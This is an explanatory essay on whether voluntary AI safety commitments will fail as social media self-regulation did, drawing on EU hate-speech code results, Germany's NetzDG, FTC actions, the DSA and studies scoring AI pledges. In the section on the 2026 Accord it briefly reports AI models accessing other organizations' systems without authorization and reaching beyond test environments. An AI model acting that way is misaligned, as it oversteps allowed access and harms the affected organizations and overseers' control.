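# Social media's failed self-regulation as a warning about voluntary AI commitments

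## The argument and the AI pledges it targets

In July 2023, seven AI companies made promises to the White House about how they would test, secure and describe their most powerful models. No law required these promises or punished a company for breaking them. Critics expect the companies to fall short, as social media companies did after years of promising to police content, protect privacy and keep users safe. Legislators eventually responded to the social media companies' failures with statutes such as the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets binding duties for online platforms and backs them with audits and fines.

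A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes, often to a government, without being legally required to. Self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The AI pledges have elements of both, because a government helped settle the wording and announced the result, but the companies alone are responsible for enforcing them.

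### The argument in steps

Critics usually make the comparison in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Social media companies made public pledges to police content, protect privacy and keep users safe.
2. The companies fell short of those pledges.
3. They fell short because the pledges were vague, no outsider verified them, nobody punished a breach, and keeping them ran against the companies' commercial interest.
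4. The voluntary commitments of AI companies share those four features.
5. So AI companies will fall short of their commitments too.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Broken promises in one industry are only a weak reason to distrust promises from another, but if the four features caused the failure, the same failure should occur wherever those features are present. That causal claim is hard to establish because the platforms' record has other possible explanations. Moderating billions of posts is difficult even for a company that badly wants to do it, and if that difficulty explains most of the shortfall, a law would not have fixed it either.

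The word "fail" can also refer to three different outcomes. The plainest is that the company does not do what it promised. A critic can show this by comparing the wording of the pledge with the company's conduct.

Insufficiency is a different complaint, in which the company keeps its promise but the promise is too weak to prevent the harm. Under the 2023 commitments, for example, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, but the commitments don't require it to hold back a model that tests badly. Perfect compliance therefore doesn't answer this complaint, which depends on evidence about harm and about whether a stricter rule would have stopped it.

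The claim that a pledge delays binding rules that would have worked better is the hardest of the three to prove. A critic has to show that legislators were ready to act, that they held off because of the pledge, and that the law they had in mind was a good one.

Making one of these outcomes less likely can make another more likely. A vague promise is hard to break, so vagueness reduces the risk of non-performance but increases the risk of insufficiency. A pledge that companies keep scrupulously may be the most effective at delaying law, because opponents of legislation can point to it, while open disregard for a pledge can bring the law sooner.

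### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the pledges. It lists eight promises in three groups, each explained in about a paragraph.

| Group | Promise | Most concrete duty in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-team models, meaning have testers attack them to find dangers, for misuse, societal risks and national security | Draw on independent experts for all major public releases in scope |
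| Safety | 2. Share information on risks with other companies and governments | Set up or join a forum for shared safety standards |
| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Limit access to staff whose job requires it; run an insider-threat program |
| Security | 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty |
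| Public trust | 5. Let users tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated | Build watermarking or provenance data, and a tool to check content |
| Public trust | 6. Report publicly on capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | Publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new release in scope |
| Public trust | 7. Prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Only general support, such as "empowering trust and safety teams" |
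| Public trust | 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Support research, education and training |

The charge of vagueness fits some of these promises much better than others. It is hard to imagine how a company could break promise 7 or 8. Anyone can check promises 4 and 6 by looking up whether a bounty program exists or whether a report came out with a model. Promise 3 is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot see who inside a company has access to the weights. Because a pledge can be precise and still be impossible to verify, the critics' argument is stronger when it treats vagueness and unverifiability as separate faults.

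Five of the eight promises (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) also apply only to generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2, so the best-known AI products on the market in July 2023 fell outside most of the promises. The wording leaves it unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, almost any leading model released since then is covered. If it means the release date, a company whose new model is slightly less powerful than a rival's has no obligations for that model under those five promises.

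The first signatories, on July 21, 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

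The document names no body to check compliance, sets no dates and includes no penalties. Independent experts take part in the red-teaming, but they test the models, and nobody is assigned to check whether the company kept its eight promises. The public reports under promise 6 come closest to letting outsiders check, but the companies write those themselves. As far as this document goes, the critics are right that compliance is mostly unverified and that companies face no punishment for breaking the pledges.

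It is less clear whether the commitments delayed law. The companies said they intended them to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. The administration called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September it described them as a bridge to government action. Outside supporters agreed. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation.

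It has not done so at the federal level. But that alone does not show that the pledge delayed a law, because there may have been no law to delay. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, guessed in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, published the week after the first signing, that the White House had turned to the companies because a split Congress left it little room to regulate. She still criticized the result ("there's no teeth here") and thought its vagueness might reflect what the companies had been willing to accept.

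### Who draws the comparison with social media

Linda Griffin (2023) gave the fullest early version of the argument in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, three weeks after the first signing. Griffin was vice president of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. She wrote of an "eerie deja vu" because the public had been through this at the birth of the internet and again with social media, and knew what happens when a few giant companies decide the course of a technology. She argued that without penalties or a watchdog, the promise of AI safety was "nothing more than a handshake agreement", and that companies interested in profits were highly likely to break it. She based this forecast on decades of watching private companies "ignore the self-written rules they promised to abide by".

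Griffin predicts that AI companies will not do what they pledged, and her argument uses most of the premises set out above. But the essay offers little evidence. It names no specific pledge that a social media company made or broke, so it gives a reader who doubts premise 2 no reason to change their mind. Griffin is more specific about the AI commitments, which she considers insufficient. She wanted clearer language on public reports, validation of the red-teaming by independent experts, and some acknowledgment that robust watermarking is hard. She also objected that academics and civil society groups had little part in drafting the text. Mozilla has a stake in the matter, since it competes with Google and Microsoft in browsers and Griffin asked for "mission oriented corporations" to be included. That is a reason to read the essay as advocacy, but it does not make the argument wrong.

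Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded" and had recently cut their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. Those cuts were a sign that commercial pressure was pushing the companies to do less of this work.

The Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, makes the comparison more bluntly in *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*. It says the AI industry relies on "the same playbook" of promised self-regulation, and that many of the same corporations lead it. But the group also thinks that fines on social media companies achieved little, and likens them to a $75 speeding ticket for a multimillionaire. If that is right, it complicates premise 3, because the platforms disappointed both with and without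 penalties. The lesson would then be as much about the size of the penalty as about whether a pledge is voluntary.

### The 2026 Accord

Three years later, on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed a second White House pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The document is also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The accord followed embarrassing disclosures by three of the companies. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems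 without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits", whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned (whether it behaves as its makers intend), during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to keep models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
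2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

This goes further on verification than the 2023 text, which included no auditor for a company's own controls, so Premise 4 is weaker here. But the company picks its auditor, and the auditor reports its findings to the board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish those findings, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reports.

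Nothing has changed on penalties for breaking pledges. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. By contrast, breaking the EU's AI rules can cost these firms up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

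The Accord is also less supportive of legislation than its predecessor. In 2023 the White House wrote that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws". The 2026 signatories wrote only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Duball described the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. The worry that a pledge will delay legislation is therefore more natural than it was in 2023, but it faces the same difficulty, because Congress was already at an impasse and Trump did not need a pledge to stop a bill he opposed.

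It was harder to say whether safety conflicts with commercial interest, because the evidence was mixed. Huang told the gathering that trust and innovation were not in conflict. NPR noted that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, which suggests that revenue does not always win. But Zachary Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the Tuesday of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

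The signatories and their allies disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim of mission accomplished. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the pact a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the Accord was meant to balance regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. NPR also observed that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had committed to them before. Those promises are easy to keep and add less than the ceremony implied.

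The Accord quickly drew criticism. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is mainly that the Accord does not go far enough, and it applies to words such as "robust", which each company can interpret for itself. The congressman Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, complained that the pledge had no penalties and no timeline, and said that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated it. Khanna compared AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and drug manufacturers, none of which may certify their own safety. His argument differs from the one based on social media because he starts from industries where binding rules are already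 normal and asks why AI should be an exception. It therefore does not depend on why the platforms failed.

Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), came closer to the social media precedent. On October 4 she called on Congress to help regulate AI. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said, as quoted in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her statement extends premise 2 from social media to the whole technology industry.

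Half of Khanna's complaint no longer applies. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on dates in early December. The task force expects internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by December 31, 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by January 31, 2027. The consequences for a company that misses a date are unknown, but the deadlines make it easier to detect when a company hasn't kept its commitments than it was under the 2023 text, which had none.

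In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed another pledge, this one from Britain. The Dumfries House Principles are ten principles for human-centered AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.

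## What social media companies promised and what monitors found

Critics who cite social media as a warning seldom name a specific promise. Companies made some of the best-documented promises to European governments, which then arranged for outsiders to check whether the companies kept them.

### Germany's agreement on illegal posts

In 2015 Germany's justice ministry brought Facebook, Google (which owns YouTube) and Twitter into a task force on online hate crime. The companies promised to make it easy to report posts, have qualified staff review most reported posts within 24 hours, and delete those that broke German law. These terms appear in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), the bill that replaced the agreement with binding rules.

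The youth-protection organization jugendschutz.net used federal money to test the companies. Its testers looked for posts they considered criminal, such as Holocaust denial and banned Nazi symbols, and reported them as ordinary users would. In July and August 2016, Facebook removed 46% of the posts, YouTube 10% and Twitter 1%. By early 2017, YouTube's removal rate had risen to 90%, but Facebook's had fallen to 39% and Twitter's was still 1%. In the 2017 test, YouTube removed 82% of the posts within 24 hours, the period named in the promise, while Facebook removed 31% and Twitter 0%, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group.

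The difficulty of telling illegal speech from legal speech explains little of the shortfall. In 2016, when the testers reported the surviving posts again through privileged accounts or by contacting the companies directly, removals rose to 91% at Facebook and 82% at Twitter, according to phys.org's *Germany* (2016). So the companies agreed that most of these posts had to go, but they handled ordinary users' complaints badly. Volume may be part of the reason, since the bill's drafters estimated that the networks received at least 500,000 such complaints a year from Germany.

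YouTube's improvement complicates the critics' argument, since YouTube had made the same promise as Twitter and also faced no penalties. But Heiko Maas, the justice minister, put pressure on the industry between the two tests by publicly warning Facebook and Twitter that they had months to improve or face legal measures. Any such law was likely to cover YouTube too.

Germany still passed a law, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took effect on October 1, 2017. It gave networks with more than two million users in Germany 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts and seven days in complex cases, and it required them to publish figures on complaints twice a year. Fines could reach €50 million, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018).

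Opponents feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe, but the first reports don't look like indiscriminate deletion. In the first half of 2018, Facebook acted on 21% of reported items, YouTube on 27% and Twitter on 11%, according to figures compiled by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. These figures can't rule out over-removal, because they don't show whether the deleted posts were illegal. Facebook also listed oddly few reported items, 1,704 against about 215,000 for YouTube. In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

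Some evidence suggests that the law reduced hate. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful after it took effect, and that hate crimes against refugees fell slightly more in places where far-right social media use was heavier.

### The EU's hate speech code

In May 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed a similar code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies' central promise was again to review most reports within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. Outside organizations, mostly civil society groups, tested this by reporting posts in rounds of about six weeks. The first round involved 12 groups and 600 reports, according to the European Commission (2016). By 2022 a round involved 36 organizations and 3,634 reports.

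The company figures below come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The averages come from the Commission's reports on each round, supplemented for 2017 and 2018 by EUbusiness and DW's *Social media firms step up hate speech removal* (2018).

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, average | Facebook removed | YouTube removed | Twitter removed |
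|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59.1% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 71.7% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71.0% | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

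The removal rate more than doubled in the first six months, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of failure. It then held at around 70% until 2020 before dropping by more than eight points. The share of reports that companies reviewed within a day fell much further, but on average they were still keeping their promise in 2022 because they had only promised to review a majority of reports that quickly.

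The removal rates are hard to interpret as a score because the companies sometimes disagreed that a post was illegal. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases and YouTube 3%. A company that removed everything the testers reported might also be deleting lawful speech. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) called an average above 70% satisfactory for that reason. It also credited the code with other improvements. Companies had rarely replied to users' reports before 2016, and YouTube had expanded its network of expert organizations, whose reports get special treatment, from 10 to 46.

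The groups that did the testing doubted that the official results reflected normal behavior. The Commission kept the exact dates secret but told companies roughly when each round would take place, and the testers believed the companies could spot the unusual pattern of reports. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) quotes one participant as saying that "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the tests. Several groups ran their own rounds at other times. In one set of comparisons from 2018 to 2020, the companies nearly always removed more posts within 24 hours during official rounds than during unofficial ones. A larger project monitored five platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, and most fell well short of their commitments.

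These comparisons suggest that the official figures are an upper estimate, though they don't prove that companies staged their performance, since the posts and countries varied between rounds. The groups kept taking part, partly because the code had given them a working relationship with the companies. Some said the platforms had approached them after the code began.

The hate speech code also provides unusually direct evidence that a pledge can delay legislation. The Commission had repeatedly threatened to legislate if the voluntary approach failed. Agence Europe's *Online hate speech, less likelihood of EU rules for Internet giants* reported that legislation became less likely when the Commission published good results in January 2018. Technology companies argued that the results showed laws like Germany's to be unnecessary. The pledge made a law less likely for a time, but this doesn't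 show that a law passed in 2018 would have been better than the code, or than the DSA, which entered into force in November 2022.

The code became part of the DSA in January 2025, when the Commission and national regulators endorsed a revised version. The largest signatories now face annual independent audits of whether they follow it. In the first test, in late 2025, the platforms again reviewed most reports within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The method had changed too much to compare the results with earlier rounds. Most of the platforms tested disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, in some instances apparently because testers had used the wrong reporting channel.

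### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a separate EU code on disinformation in October 2018. Its 15 commitments included making political advertising transparent, acting against fake accounts and helping researchers study false information. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept, and wrote their own annual progress reports.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) found real changes after the first year. Before the 2019 European elections, platforms labeled political advertisements and put them in searchable public archives for the first time in the EU. Google, Facebook and Twitter also reported blocking large numbers of advertisements and fake accounts, but they gave only worldwide totals for fake accounts, which made it impossible to judge the effect in Europe.

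The assessment also records clear breaches. The signatories had promised to choose an independent organization to review their reports but never produced such a review, which Commission staff described as "in breach of the Code". The platforms had also promised to define "issue-based advertising" (advertisements on social questions such as health or the environment), but only Facebook did so. Researchers' access to data remained "episodic and arbitrary". The only sanction was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to expel a peer.

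Before the elections, the Commission had closely monitored three areas: advertising revenue for disinformation sites, political advertising and fake accounts. The assessment found more progress in these areas than in the two that this monitoring left out, help for users and help for researchers. Outside scrutiny may therefore have made a difference even without fines, although the monitored tasks may also have been easier or more urgent.

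The Commission and the companies replaced the code with a longer and more specific version in June 2022. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left it in May 2023. The code's harshest penalty was expulsion, which does little to deter a company that wants to leave. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators endorsed this code under the DSA as well, with effect from July. Joining is still voluntary, but a platform that stays out must still meet the DSA's own duties.

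### Facebook's privacy promises

In the United States, a company can break the law by breaking a promise, such as one about privacy, that it may have been free not to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The rule works best against specific claims, because a promise only to "take privacy seriously" contains little that the FTC could prove false.

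In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private while repeatedly allowing it to be shared and made public. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The settlement order, final in 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, because the company had violated that order.

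The first half of this history supports the critics, since Facebook made public promises and, according to the FTC, broke them. The second half fits their argument less well, because between 2012 and 2019 Facebook broke a binding order backed by outside assessors and the threat of penalties. Legal force did not ensure compliance either, but it did allow the FTC to impose a large fine, which it had not done for the original broken promises.

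### Promises about children's safety

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has long said in its terms of use that children under 13 may not have accounts on Facebook or Instagram. On April 29, 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against the company over its age checks for children under 13.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, partly by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set civil penalties of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that their apps had harmed her mental health as a child. Meta disputed both verdicts. The New Mexico case bears more directly on broken promises, because the Los Angeles jury could find the companies negligent whether or not they had promised anything.

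Companies have done much better at detecting known images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which converts an image into a digital fingerprint. Companies compare uploads with a shared list of fingerprints and can recognize a known image even after someone has resized it. US law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but searching for them is voluntary. In 2020 companies sent more than 21 million reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. About 20 million came from Facebook, which suggests effort was very uneven across the industry.

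### Researcher access and the Digital Services Act

Outside researchers need data from the platforms to check most of the promises described above. For some years the companies supplied much of it, but on terms they could change. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, describes three reversals. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free access for academics to its data interface and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Belli concludes that access that depends on a company's goodwill can disappear at any time.

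Facebook said the New York University project threatened users' privacy, and it cited its duties under the FTC order. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest. Privacy is a real concern when researchers collect personal data, but Facebook was a poor judge of it here because the research was about the company's own conduct.

The DSA makes data access a legal duty. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check compliance each year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices.

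On December 5, 2025, three years after the law entered into force, the Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, as Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found that X had used deceptive paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission later accepted a plan in which X promised to give eligible researchers free and timely access and to stop forbidding them to collect public data automatically. This is the clearest case in which the Commission has used the law to win back something that a company had offered voluntarily and then withdrawn. But it took more than two years, and X still has to carry out the plan.

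Other cases are slower or less complete. The Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless", according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The Commission issued a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook in July, more than two years after opening that investigation. On December 3 it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, as The News International's *Meta faces EU fines over Facebook and Instagram scam concerns* (2026) reported. After a preliminary finding, a company can inspect the evidence and respond, and the Commission may still decide not to fine it.

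Some changes have come without a fine. For example, Meta committed to making it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. But outsiders have had trouble judging how well the Commission builds its cases. It did not publish its decision against X, and Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the text became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

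## How far AI companies have kept their promises

The White House commitments had no equivalent of the EU's test rounds for hate speech. Researchers who wanted to check whether companies had kept them had to rely mostly on what the companies published about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their promises. The researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

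Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgment.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

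The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. Six of those seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. The type of company therefore probably matters more than when it signed.

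Scores varied even more between promises than between the two groups of signatories:

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Eight companies got full marks without making audio or visual models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
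| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every risk on the White House's list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
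| Model-weight security | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The signatories' public reporting fits the critics' claim about commercial interest. Every signatory described its model's abilities, which also advertises the model. Most published no safety evaluations that met the scoring standard, and such evaluations can embarrass a company.

The 16 companies together scored 17% on model-weight security. This promise has three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other eleven companies met none, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

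The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, because Palantir has all three points in its tables but none in its text. The text is probably right, since it also says that no company got full marks and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat program. The discrepancy barely affects the overall average, which is 53.3% with Palantir's three points and 52.7% without them.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting committed the companies to publish information, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason to say nothing, because details of its defenses could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger. Some companies also lost points on promises that hardly applied to them,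 such as protecting model weights when they mostly don't develop models.

Other parts of the method raise the companies' scores. A company could earn points for a promise that didn't apply to it, as happened with watermarking. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. It is hard to tell whether the generous rules raise scores more than the harsh ones lower them.

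The scores also do not show what the companies would have done without the pledge. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether the companies changed their behavior.

### Other reviews of AI promises

Melissa Heikkilä had reached similar conclusions in *MIT Technology Review* a year after the first signing. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for reporting flaws.

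In the newsletter Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's program excluded all problems with its models.

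Yet Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding reports of flaws. OpenAI may have widened its program in the meantime, or the indicators may be lenient. OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A published description of a test is weak evidence of how carefully the company carried it out.

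Twenty-seven companies, including AI developers and social media platforms, signed a separate accord at a security conference in Munich in February 2024, promising to help stop deceptive AI content from disrupting elections. They made eight commitments, including detecting such content, labeling it and telling the public what they were doing about it. A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compared the companies' statements in reply to a US senator, on the accord's website and to the center itself in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

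About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center, and fewer than half sent the website a progress report. On average, their answers addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so this figure doesn't measure compliance. A company could address a commitment with a vague sentence, as X did when it wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation.

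The accord's signatories had promised the public transparency, so a company that reported nothing broke at least that promise. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of failure here than in the White House study. Results were mixed among both social media companies and AI developers. TikTok and OpenAI answered all three requests, while X and the image-model developer Stability AI gave thin answers. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but that doesn't show the accord worked, since the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

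### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a public document. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists the terms. Each company would define thresholds of intolerable risk and publish details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would also not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

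The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, tracked whether companies met their commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the tracker found that six companies had fully met them by the February 10 deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral were among those that had missed some part of the promise, according to The Midas Project (2025).

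Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety policies. Ten of them had signed at Seoul, and the other two, Nvidia and Magic, had joined later. Of the remaining original signatories, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

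Ten of the 16 companies produced the main document they had promised, some of them late. The result is mixed even though the promise mostly required a company to write down its own rules. Nobody punished the companies that published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

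Whether Google kept its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on what counts as a release. Google made the model available in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and it had described the March version as experimental. The safety information came late if an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release. Otherwise, Google can let many people use a model before its reporting duties begin.

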